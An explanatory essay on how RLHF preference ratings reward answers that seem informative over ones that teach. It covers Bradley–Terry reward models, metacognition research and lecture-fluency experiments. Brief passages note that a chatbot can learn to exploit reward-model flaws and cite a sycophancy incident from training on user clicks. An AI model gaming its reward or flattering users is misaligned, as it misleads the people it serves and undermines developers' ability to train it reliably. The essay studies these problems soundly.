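# Why human raters reward AI answers that seem informative over answers that inform

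## How AI answers are rated and what it means to inform

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word or word fragment. A model trained only to predict text writes fluently but often ignores what the user asked for. Developers therefore train it further on the judgments of people who read its answers and say which they prefer. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Companies also use such judgments when deciding whether to release a new version.

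*Raters* are the people who judge AI answers, whether they are paid by a company or are ordinary users of the chatbot. They usually judge an answer right after reading it. This works for a joke or a slogan, because the rater can see the whole product on the screen. But the value of an explanation depends partly on what the reader can remember and use later. A rater who decides within minutes cannot observe that, so the rating records how informative the answer seems at the time.

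### Collecting the ratings

In a *preference comparison*, the rater reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer. Some projects also record how strong the preference is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose among five options, from "A much better" to "B much better". Ouyang and colleagues had each rater rank four to nine answers at once, which is faster because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Other projects ask for a number. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants scored each of up to four answers to their own question from 1 to 100, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. The coarsest rating is a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at these clicks when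 it tests a new version on a small group of users, and it also trained on them for an April 2025 update.

Paid raters and users have different weaknesses. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, but the contractors mostly judged answers to other people's questions and had to guess what the questioner wanted. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to their own question and asks them to choose. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that these users know their questions best but have no incentive to choose carefully.

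Even a demanding comparison takes only minutes, and the rater decides with both answers still on the screen. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) report an average of about seven minutes, including reading time, for a choice between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Waiting a few days does not in itself change what a rating measures. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Because they saw the same pairs again, the figure measures how stable their preferences were, not what they remembered.

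Raters also disagree with one another. In the InstructGPT project, pairs of raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Developers can average out random disagreement by collecting more ratings, or they can filter out careless raters. Cai and Li filter raters by statistically estimating how attentive each user is. In their model, a perfectly attentive user prefers each answer as often as the whole population would. Neither method corrects a mistake that most people make in the same direction, because both treat the majority's preference as correct.

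### Two answers about a medical test

The following example is invented. A user writes that a screening test for a rare disease has come back positive, and asks why the doctor thinks it is probably a false alarm. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects everyone who has it, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. (The figures are those of a classic problem in research on reasoning, which *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* discusses.)

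Answer A is polished and complete. It opens with the conclusion that only about 2% of people with a positive result have the disease. It then defines the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate and presents Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, with the figures filled in. It ends with a short paragraph on follow-up testing, and clear headings make it easy to read.

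Answer B is plainer. It describes an imaginary group of 1,000 people, one of whom is ill and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. The reader then has to work out what fraction of all the positive results belongs to the ill person. The solution, 1 in 51 or about 2%, appears underneath.

Both answers are correct. A rater comparing them may well prefer A, which looks more thorough and takes no effort. The same rater may later fail to solve a new problem that B would have prepared them for.

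### From a choice to a training target

People cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict their judgments. This *reward model* is usually itself a language model, modified so that it outputs a single number, the score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the statistics in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

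$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about the medical test and 73 choose A. The formula gives 73% when the scores differ by about 1, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so a reward model that fits these choices will score A about one point above B. The scores could be 1 and 0, or 8 and 7, because the formula uses only their difference. A high score means that raters would probably choose the answer over a lower-scoring one, but it has no fixed relation to how much anyone learned.

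To train the reward model, the developer computes a loss for each recorded choice, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model scores A one point above B, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a vote for B adds 1.31. The training algorithm adjusts the model to minimize the average loss. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this stage. From that many cases, a reward model can learn which features of a text tend to go with being chosen, and it scores new answers accordingly. In a separate check, their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose choices they had been trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other raters.

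The score then becomes a target. The chatbot writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training looks for the version $\pi$ of the chatbot that maximises

$$\text{average score} - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the chatbot for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the version that existed before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift, and $\tau$ sets how heavily it counts. Developers include the penalty because the chatbot may otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. An alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on the recorded choices without a separate reward model.

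Ratings are seldom the only influence on training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. But to the extent that ratings count and raters favour answers like A, training moves the chatbot towards A's style. Later experiments have measured the effects.

### What it means to inform

An answer *informs* a reader when it changes what they can correctly recall, explain or do without the answer in front of them. Researchers can measure this change by testing people before and after reading, or by comparing people who read different answers, as long as nobody can consult the text during the test. Whether an answer informs also depends on the reader. A statistician who has used Bayes' theorem for years learns nothing from either answer about the medical test, while a first-year student might learn a good deal.

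A true explanation does not inform a reader who cannot follow it. Liu and colleagues illustrate preference data with a PRISM conversation in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and the user preferred the other model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a current source. The preferred answer was also the true one, and a reader who remembered it had learned something. A and B are both correct, however, so truth is not enough to choose between them.

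The amount of information in a text is also a poor guide to how much it informs. Answer A contains more than B, including two definitions, a theorem and advice on follow-up tests. But a reader who understands only half of A and soon forgets the rest may be left with less information than B contains.

The confusion that matters most for ratings is between informing and *apparent informativeness*, which is how informative an answer seems to someone who has just read it. People do want to be informed. PRISM participants rated the importance of "factual and informative responses" at 89 out of 100 on average, but people cannot observe this quality directly. Chen and colleagues describe the rater's position with the lens model from research on judgment, in which a judge infers a hidden quality from visible cues. In an AI answer, the cues may include length and layout. Ease of reading can have a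 similar influence through *processing fluency*, the felt ease of taking in information. A rater can sincerely feel informed by answer A and still be unable to reproduce its reasoning.

### Performance with the answer at hand and learning without it

Psychologists draw a related distinction between *performance* and *learning*. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during study or immediately after it. People and animals can learn without performing better, and they can perform better without learning. In a 1930 experiment, one group of rats spent ten days in a maze without a food reward and kept making errors. When the experimenters introduced food on the eleventh day, the group's errors fell at once to about the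 level of rats that had received food all along, which showed that they had been learning the maze even though their performance had not reflected it.

People can perform better with AI while learning less. Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised their performance on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. But Fan also reports a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Good performance with an AI can therefore accompany either more learning or less, and only a test without the AI can show which has occurred.

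Smaller studies had results similar to Bastani's. In a reading-comprehension experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants who had worked with an AI solved 76% of the final problems after the researchers took it away, compared with 89% in the control group. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants in the logic-puzzle study chose whether to ask for help, so part of that gap may come from differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

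Researchers do not always distinguish performance from learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure student learning. It found a large gain in academic performance, which they think probably reflects success on the immediate task. Some research on helpfulness has a similar limit. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* that standard feedback assumes people can identify what helps them. They tested this assumption by measuring how quickly and accurately people solved problems while following an AI-written plan. This is a stricter measure than a preference because people have to use the text, but it still measures performance rather than learning.

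In the medical test example, a reader with answer A on the screen can perform well by copying the 2% figure. Learning would show a week later on a *transfer question*, which applies what the answer explained to a case it did not cover. Suppose that 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and that a mammogram detects 80% of those cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of the other women. What share of the women with a positive result have cancer? A reader who remembers B's method imagines 10,000 women, counts 80 true positives and about 950 false ones, and gets 80 in 1,030, or about 7.8%. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* gives the same figure. A reader who remembers only A's conclusion may answer 2%.

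Experiments make B's advantage plausible. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reviews research in which 18% of participants solved the rare-disease problem in its original wording and 72% of another group solved a version that used counts. But those studies changed the wording of the problem itself, while A and B are explanations that people read beforehand.

Counts also don't guarantee a correct answer. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which only 24% of people solved such problems with counts, against 4% with probabilities. Their own study found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. B might therefore not help many of its readers. Raters' preference for A is also an assumption of the example.

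### When the difference matters

The difference between seeming informative and informing matters when a user wants to understand something or make a decision. The patient with the positive result has to decide how much to worry and whether to accept a further procedure. Doctors need the same understanding, and many lack it. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes a study in which 24 experienced physicians received identical figures about a bowel-cancer screening test. Their estimates of the chance of cancer after a positive result ranged from 1% to 99%, but the correct figure was about 5%. Of another 24 physicians who received the figures as counts, 16 found the right answer.

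The gap matters less when the user wants a fact to use once or a finished product. Someone who asks for a cover letter needs a good letter, and can judge much of its quality by reading it. Such requests are common. In the InstructGPT comparison data, 45.6% of the prompts asked the model to generate text, and 12.4% were open questions. But people also often use chatbots to study. Fan reports that roughly one in eight conversations on one major assistant platform are about coursework, for which a student may want an explanation to learn from or an essay to hand in.

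## How readers judge whether they have understood

A person who has just read an explanation can only estimate how much of it they will remember next week. Psychologists call this estimate a *judgment of learning*. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they are that they will recall each one. They then take a memory test, and the researchers compare the estimates with the results.

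The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 1997 that people make the estimate from cues rather than by checking how strong the new memory is. *The effect of emotional valence and font size on metacognition and memory* (2024) explains that his cue-utilization account distinguishes three kinds. Intrinsic cues belong to the material itself, such as how common a word is. Extrinsic cues come from the conditions of study, such as the size of the print or the time allowed. Mnemonic cues come from the learner's own experience, such as how readily something comes to mind. For someone reading answer A about the medical test, the difficulty of Bayes' theorem is an intrinsic cue, the clear headings are an extrinsic cue, and the feeling of having followed every line is a mnemonic cue.

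People can use several cues at once. *The contribution of metamemory beliefs to the font size effect* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Undorf and colleagues that varied the print size, repetition, concreteness and emotional content of words. Participants took all four into account.

Readers are tempted to judge their understanding by how easy a text is to read, or its processing fluency, because they notice ease immediately and it often accompanies success. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* (2016) cites work by Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman that links ease to fast and accurate thinking. People who find a task easy tend to infer that they are doing well at it. Legible type, familiar vocabulary and an orderly argument can all make reading easier, and the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer have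 argued that ease from different sources affects judgment in similar ways. A reader who recognises the term "false positive" may therefore feel that they understand the calculation that uses it.

Readers can also judge their understanding more deliberately, using their beliefs about what a good explanation does, such as defining its terms and covering every aspect of the question. A reader who sees these features can conclude that they have learned something, regardless of how the reading felt.

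### Cues and the quality they stand for

The lens model, which Chen and colleagues applied to raters of AI answers, separates two relationships that are easy to run together. One is how strongly a cue affects the judgment, called its *utilization*. The other is how closely the cue goes with the hidden quality, called its *validity*. If a judgment is related to learning only through a single cue, its accuracy is the product of the two correlations:

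$$r_{\text{judgment, learning}} = r_{\text{judgment, cue}} \times r_{\text{cue, learning}}$$

Suppose that a rater's judgments correlate at 0.8 with ease of reading, and that ease correlates at 0.3 with later test scores. If the judgments are related to the scores only through ease, they correlate with the scores at 0.24. Even a rater who judged by ease with perfect consistency would reach only 0.3. Careful raters can therefore agree with one another and still be poor judges of how well an answer informs.

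Mental effort is one such cue. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that learners who felt they were working harder gave lower estimates of their learning. But effort was related only indirectly to how much they had learned.

### How accurate the judgments are

Researchers study how well people judge their own understanding by having them read several texts, predict their test scores for each, and then take the tests. The predictions can be accurate in two senses. Someone who predicts scores of 90, 80 and 70 and gets 60, 50 and 40 has perfect *relative* accuracy, because the order is right, but poor *absolute* accuracy, because every prediction is 30 points too high. Relative accuracy matters more for a preference comparison, in which the rater only has to say which answer is better.

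Relative accuracy is low. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts*, combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between predicted and tested comprehension (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). Hildenbrand, Sarmento and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual Overlap Among Texts Impedes Comprehension Monitoring*, put the average for adults at about 0.27 and note that it is lower in some settings.

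Many of these studies use a coefficient called gamma. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026) gives typical values of 0.25 to 0.27. A gamma of 0.26 means that, among pairs of texts that differ in both prediction and score, the reader puts 63% in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure does not apply directly to AI answers, because the texts in these experiments usually cover different topics, while a rater compares two answers to one question. The rater may find that easier, because the subject is the same, or harder, because the answers are more alike. The 2007 review *Metacomprehension* agrees that accuracy is generally poor, but argues that the standard experimental procedure may limit it, and describes another with which people did much better.

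Readers find it harder to judge whether they understand a text than whether they remember a single fact. Someone who has studied the pair "dog–spoon" can look at "dog" and see whether "spoon" comes to mind. A comprehension test often requires an inference that the text never states, so the reader can't run the same quick check. A reader of Answer A can easily check that they remember the 2% figure, but that doesn't test whether they understand the reasoning behind it.

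Choosing brighter raters might not solve the problem. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (2025) reports a meta-analysis of 2,406 people in which better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. They recalled more of the items they had expected to forget. The study measured learning ability, not expertise in a subject, so it doesn't show whether a statistician would be a better judge of the two medical answers.

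### Large print and the confidence it creates

Correlations show that the judgments are inaccurate, and experiments that change a single cue show why. The best-studied cue is print size. In 2008 Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel showed people words in 18-point or 48-point type. Participants expected to remember the larger words better, but they recalled both sizes about equally well. Warning them about the illusion did not remove it.

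Fan and colleagues compared an invalid cue with a valid one. They had 32 students study 40 Chinese words for four seconds each. Half the words were in very large type and the rest in very small type; half were common and the rest rare. After each word, the students rated how sure they were of remembering it. They then did arithmetic for three minutes and wrote down all the words they could recall.

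| Words | Average prediction | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Large print | 56.6% | 44.5% |
| Small print | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Common | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| Rare | 42.2% | 31.7% |

The students expected to do about 23 points better on common words than on rare ones, and they did. They also expected large print to help by 5.5 points, but the actual difference was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They were using a good cue, word frequency, and a poor one, print size, in the same session, and could not tell from the task which was which. Their predictions were also about ten points too high overall.

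Large print may help memory a little. Luna, Martin-Luengo and Albuquerque (2018) combined 28 experiments and found a very small advantage of 0.08 standard deviations (SD), although no single experiment had detected it. In *Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory*, Chang and Brainerd (2022) analysed 93 experiments on people's predictions of what they would remember and 103 on memory, and also found a small benefit to memory. The effect on predictions is much larger, at 0.39 SD in the figures that Chang and Brainerd later corrected. People correctly predict the direction of the effect but greatly overestimate its size.

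#### Ease or beliefs about ease

Researchers disagree about why people predict they will remember words better when the words are in large print. One explanation is that people read large words more easily and take that ease as a sign of learning. The other is that people already believe large words are more memorable and base their predictions on that belief.

Chang and Brainerd review the evidence for both explanations. In favour of ease, Yang and colleagues found that people identified words in large print faster, and that this difference in speed statistically accounted for some of the difference in predictions. But Mueller and colleagues found that print size made no difference to how quickly people recognised a string of letters as a word, or to how long they chose to study it. Yang's group replied that those two measures are too crude to detect ease of perception.

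The evidence for beliefs is more direct. In *How Much Do Metamemory Beliefs Contribute to the Font-Size Effect*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2015) asked people how well they expected to remember large and small words, and also had them predict their memory for individual words. The people who expected large print to help most also showed the largest effect in their predictions for individual words. Blake and Castel (2018) tried to change people's beliefs by telling them about research that implied large print was better and giving them feedback on their recall. In similar studies, telling people that small print is easier or more memorable sometimes reduced the effect and sometimes eliminated it.

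Undorf and Zimdahl showed people words in 48 sizes, from 6 to 500 points, and asked them to predict how well they would remember each one. At the viewing distance used, words are easiest to read between roughly 17 and 161 points, and enormous words are harder to take in. Predictions kept rising even for the largest words, which is hard to explain by ease of reading alone.

However, beliefs about print size do not always explain its effect on predictions. When Fan and colleagues mixed common and rare words in one list, the students' prior beliefs no longer accounted for the effect. In lists of only one type, beliefs mattered for rare words but not for common ones. Both routes probably operate, and how much each matters depends on what other information the person has.

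A developer could try to correct raters' false beliefs with instructions, but an impression that a text is easy arises during reading and may persist despite them.

#### Why side-by-side comparison matters

Some psychologists doubt that these effects matter outside the laboratory. Michael Serra argues in *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations* that the effects are fragile because they usually appear only when a person sees both the easy and the hard format, and they shrink when the material offers better cues. People rely on the look of the print when they study only unrelated word pairs such as "cat–fork", but ignore it when the list also contains related pairs such as "flame–fire". *Do Judgments of Learning Impair Recall When Uninformative Cues Are Salient* (2023) likewise found that print size had almost no effect on predictions for word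 pairs, which averaged 38.6 for large print and 37.5 for regular print.

On Serra's account, formatting is less likely to mislead a student with one badly photocopied article than a rater in a preference comparison, who always sees two versions and is asked to compare them. If one answer has clean headings and the other is a block of text, the rater sees the kind of contrast that produces the effect in experiments. But two AI answers usually differ in substance too, which gives the rater other cues. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-up on a single answer should be less sensitive to formatting, because the user has nothing beside it to compare.

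### The illusion of explanatory depth

Print size is a superficial cue that a rater might learn to disregard. People can also misjudge how much of an explanation they know. Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it.

People often think they understand how things work better than they do, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterward they rated their understanding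 lower than they had at the start, because trying to explain the items had shown them how little they knew.

Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller drop for facts, such as national capitals, and for the plots of films. They found none for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. This is partly because people can check whether they know a fact by trying to recall it. Someone who cannot name the capital of Peru notices at once. An explanation has no obvious endpoint because every step can be explained further, so a person who knows the first layer may not notice that the next is missing. The illusion was also strongest for things with visible mechanisms. A person can work out much of how a bicycle functions by looking at it, and may mistakenly think they already knew it.

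People also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker. They want to know which button to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help. Similarly, a person asked to rate how well they understand a device may instead rate how well they can use it.

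*Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) tested whether this confusion produces the illusion. The study asked 83 students about a zipper and a manual air pump. Some gave the usual general rating, while others rated how well they understood the physical workings. The more specific question reduced the later drop in ratings by 0.60 SD across the two objects combined, and eliminated it for the air pump. Much of the original effect may therefore come from a vague question. Raters of AI answers usually get questions that are at least as vague. Someone who says that an explanation of a medical test was helpful may mean that they now know what to ask their doctor, or that they could redo the calculation.

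A second criticism is that the drop in ratings from before to after an explanation overstates how much people learn about a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers, Budge and colleagues (2023) found in three preregistered experiments that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things they have not tried to explain.

The University of Waterloo thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* offers a way to reconcile these results by proposing that a failed explanation both exposes the gaps in one topic and makes people feel less knowledgeable in general. Its evidence includes ChatGPT's scores of the quality of participants' explanations. People who had overrated themselves most lowered their ratings most, but only for the items they had explained. The thesis also found the illusion for familiar film plots,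 contrary to the 2002 results, but again found none for common procedures. Explanations therefore differ less sharply from other kinds of knowledge than Rozenblit and Keil thought.

These experiments asked about things people already believed they understood, while a rater judges an answer they have just read. Applying the results to raters is therefore an inference, though a plausible one. An explanation on the screen makes the mechanism visible, so a reader can follow each step of Bayes' theorem with the figures in place without having to produce any step themselves. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that viewers of online videos may similarly mistake understanding what they observe for understanding the underlying mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that people may count what they could easily look up,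 or ask an AI, as something they know. This would make the illusion more common as AI answers become easier to get, but the essay argues this rather than showing it experimentally.

### When ease is a good sign

Ease of reading is often related to learning, so it can be a useful cue. The students in Beijing were right that common words are easier to remember. Even print size can be a valid cue for some readers. In *The Effect of Font Size on Children's Memory and Metamemory*, Halamish, Nachman and Katzir (2018) found that children in the first, fifth and sixth grades correctly predicted that they would remember words in large print better.

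The same holds for explanations. A reader who cannot untangle a sentence will not learn what it says, so an answer that defines its terms and puts its steps in order should teach more than a muddled one. A rater who prefers it because it is easier to follow is right. Ease is misleading when it comes from something that does not affect learning, such as attractive formatting or, as research on lectures has found, a confident delivery. It is also misleading when a text is easy because it leaves out the difficult part. The easiest answer about the medical test is a single sentence saying that the chance of disease is about 2%, but that sentence would not help the reader with another test.

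Making text harder to read might prevent the false confidence that easy reading can create, but it has not reliably improved learning. Some psychologists proposed that an awkward typeface would make students slow down and think more carefully. A few early experiments found better memory for hard-to-read material, but most attempts to reproduce the benefit have failed. Serra notes that even extreme changes, such as blurring the type or turning the text upside down, usually have small effects on learning, which tend to vanish when people have enough time to read.

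In experiments with word lists, the effect of legibility on memory depends on the conditions. Among the studies that Chang and Brainerd review, Yue and colleagues found that people remembered clear words better than blurred ones after two seconds of study, but not after five. Geller found an advantage for cursive script at two seconds and none at half a second. Halamish, in 12 experiments, found that people remembered 5-point words better than 18-point ones, but only when they did not have to predict their recall. Because the benefits of hard-to-read text vary so much with timing and procedure, they are a poor basis for designing explanations.

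A likely reason for the failures is that blurred type makes readers put extra effort into identifying letters, which teaches them nothing more about the subject. Answer B also takes effort, but that effort goes into the reasoning that a new problem would require. A reward model that penalized answers for being easy to read would not distinguish these two kinds of effort. It would lower the scores of clear explanations along with shallow ones, and reward prose that is merely hard to follow.

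## How student ratings compare with test scores in teaching research

University teaching is a closer parallel to AI answers than word lists are. Students hear an explanation, rate it, and often take a test on it, so researchers can compare the rating with what the students learned. Some researchers run experiments that change a lesson's presentation but not its content. Others analyse the evaluation forms students fill in at the end of a course.

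In a famous early case from 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly presented an actor to a conference of medical educators as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour. He spoke for an hour on game theory in medical education, a subject he knew nothing about, and filled the lecture with contradictions, vague references and irrelevant stories. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues report in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* that more than 90% of the audience found the lecture interesting and well organised, and nobody reported suspecting a hoax. But the lecture contained almost nothing to learn, so the study could not show how ratings relate to learning when a lecture has real content.

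### The same lecture delivered well and badly

Shana Carpenter of Iowa State University and three colleagues ran a stricter test in 2013. They filmed one instructor giving the same scripted explanation of a scientific concept in two ways, each lasting about a minute. In the fluent version she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the halting version she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled over words. Students rated the fluent instructor 4.2 out of 5 on average and the halting one 1.5. Those who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as they later did, while those who saw the halting version predicted their scores fairly accurately. The two groups' test scores did not differ significantly.

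Because a minute may be too short for a poor speaker to bore students, Carpenter and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture in 2016. Its subject was signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a real signal from noise. Students heard the instructor but did not see her, and both versions of the lecture had the same words, slides and animations. Each student watched one version, predicted their test score, rated the instructor and took a 20-question multiple-choice test. For *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (2022), Witherby and Carpenter gave the same recordings to students who watched on their own computers, where they could more easily stop paying attention.

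| Experiment | Students | Predicted score, fluent / halting | Actual score, fluent / halting | Instructor's effectiveness (1–5), fluent / halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, immediate test | 70 | 62% / 62% | 66% / 65% | 3.72 / 2.56 |
| Laboratory, test after 10 minutes | 102 | 44% / 48% | 56% / 62% | 3.09 / 2.49 |
| Laboratory, test after one day | 91 | 63% / 57% | 60% / 52% | 3.82 / 2.70 |
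| Online, first experiment | 112 | 53% / 48% | 61% / 54% | 3.42 / 2.78 |
| Online, second experiment | 214 | 54% / 52% | 56% / 55% | 3.52 / 2.84 |

Students rated the fluent instructor as more effective in all five experiments, by 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. They also thought she knew more about the subject, although both lectures used the same script. The difference in test scores, however, ranged from six points in favour of the halting lecture to eight points in favour of the fluent one, and only the eight-point difference was statistically significant.

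Unlike in the one-minute experiment, fluent delivery did not significantly raise the students' predictions. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a longer lecture with graphics gives students better cues, such as how hard the material is. Most students said they based their predictions on the material or on their own ability to learn. The 12 students who heard the fluent lecture and relied heavily on the instructor overestimated their scores, while the 21 who relied on the halting instructor did not. These groups are small and self-selected, so the result is only suggestive.

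The wording of the question also mattered. Besides predicting a percentage, students rated from 1 to 5 how well they had learned the material. In three of the five experiments, those who had heard the fluent lecture gave significantly higher ratings on this more general question, even though their predicted scores were not significantly higher. They had learned more in one of the three, the laboratory experiment with a test a day later, but not in the other two, which were online. Witherby and Carpenter conclude that students may not see the two questions as the same. Perhaps predicting a score makes people think about the test, while a general question leaves more room for their impression of the speaker.

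In the laboratory experiments, the correlation between students' predicted and actual scores was between 0.30 and 0.44. Students who expected to do well tended to do better, perhaps because they knew they were good at tests. Because these correlations compare students with one another, they do not show that a student could have told which of two lectures taught them more, which is closer to what a rater does in a preference comparison.

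Toftness and colleagues (2018) found a clearer illusion of learning with a 31-minute lecture in which students could see the instructor. In one version he moved around, gestured and varied his voice, and in the other he read from notes in a monotone. Students who watched the livelier version rated the teaching higher and believed they had learned more, but they scored no better on a test, either immediately or a day later. Both groups did better than 15 people who took the test without seeing the lecture, so the test could detect learning.

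#### When fluent delivery helped

Good delivery sometimes helps people learn. In the laboratory experiment with a one-day delay, students who heard the fluent lecture scored 60% and the others scored 52%, a difference of 0.43 SD. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, tried to reproduce the one-minute result but got a different one. Across three experiments, students who watched a fluent speaker generally predicted better recall, and they also recalled more.

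Older research on expressive lecturers, who use humour, gestures and personal stories, is similarly mixed. Carpenter and colleagues cite three studies in which expressive lecturers received higher ratings but their students did not score significantly higher on tests. But in two studies by Ware and Williams, quiz scores were about 10% higher after the expressive lecture, and in one by Coats and Smidchens, students recalled more when tested immediately afterwards. In another study, an enthusiastic style helped only students who believed the lecturer was inexperienced.

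Together, the experiments show that delivery affects ratings more strongly and more consistently than it affects learning. A student may be right to prefer the fluent lecturer, but the size of that preference is a poor measure of how much more the student learned.

Some superficial features do not change ratings of teaching. In their second experiment, Witherby and Carpenter faded the slides for half the students. Those students rated the picture quality at 68 out of 100, compared with 78 from the other students, but they did not rate the instructor or their own learning any lower. Perhaps they did not blame the instructor for a technical fault, or perhaps the clear sound made up for the poor picture. An accent, however, belongs to the speaker, and Sanchez and Khan found in 2016 that students rated a lecturer with a foreign accent as less effective than a native speaker of English, though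 they learned equally well from both.

### Active classes that taught more and felt worse

The lecture experiments changed how a teacher spoke, while *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that changed what the students did. It ran in introductory physics courses at Harvard in two semesters, and 149 students completed it.

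In the twelfth week of each course, the researchers randomly divided the students between two rooms for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, students in one room tried to solve sample problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solution. Students in the other room listened while their instructor solved the same problems. In the second class, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods, so each student experienced both methods and each instructor taught with both. This *crossover* design keeps differences between students or instructors from being mistaken for effects of the method.

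All the students also had the same slides and handouts, and those who tried the problems first then saw the same full solutions as the others. Both instructors were trained in active teaching and had experience giving polished lectures.

At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then answered 12 multiple-choice questions. A member of the research team had written the questions from a list of learning objectives without seeing the lesson materials, and the instructors did not see the test.

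Students scored 0.46 SD higher after the active class but rated their own learning 0.56 SD lower. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student from the active class would outscore about 68% of students from the lecture. A university that chose between the two methods by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the lecture, even though students learned less from it.

In follow-up interviews with 17 students, 15 said that the active classes were disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 described frustration or confusion. None complained about working in groups. Students who rated their instructor as more effective also reported learning more. Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, the type of class no longer predicted the feeling of learning. Further interviews suggested that students understood "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. This fits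 the idea that students mistook a smooth presentation for learning, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because students rated their instructor and their own learning in the same survey.

Students also seem to have treated effort as a sign of failure. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) examined this by asking people to rate ways of studying, such as rereading material and testing themselves on it. Those who found a method more effortful thought it taught them less and were less likely to choose it. In one of the studies, people who chose the more effortful method remembered more in the long term.

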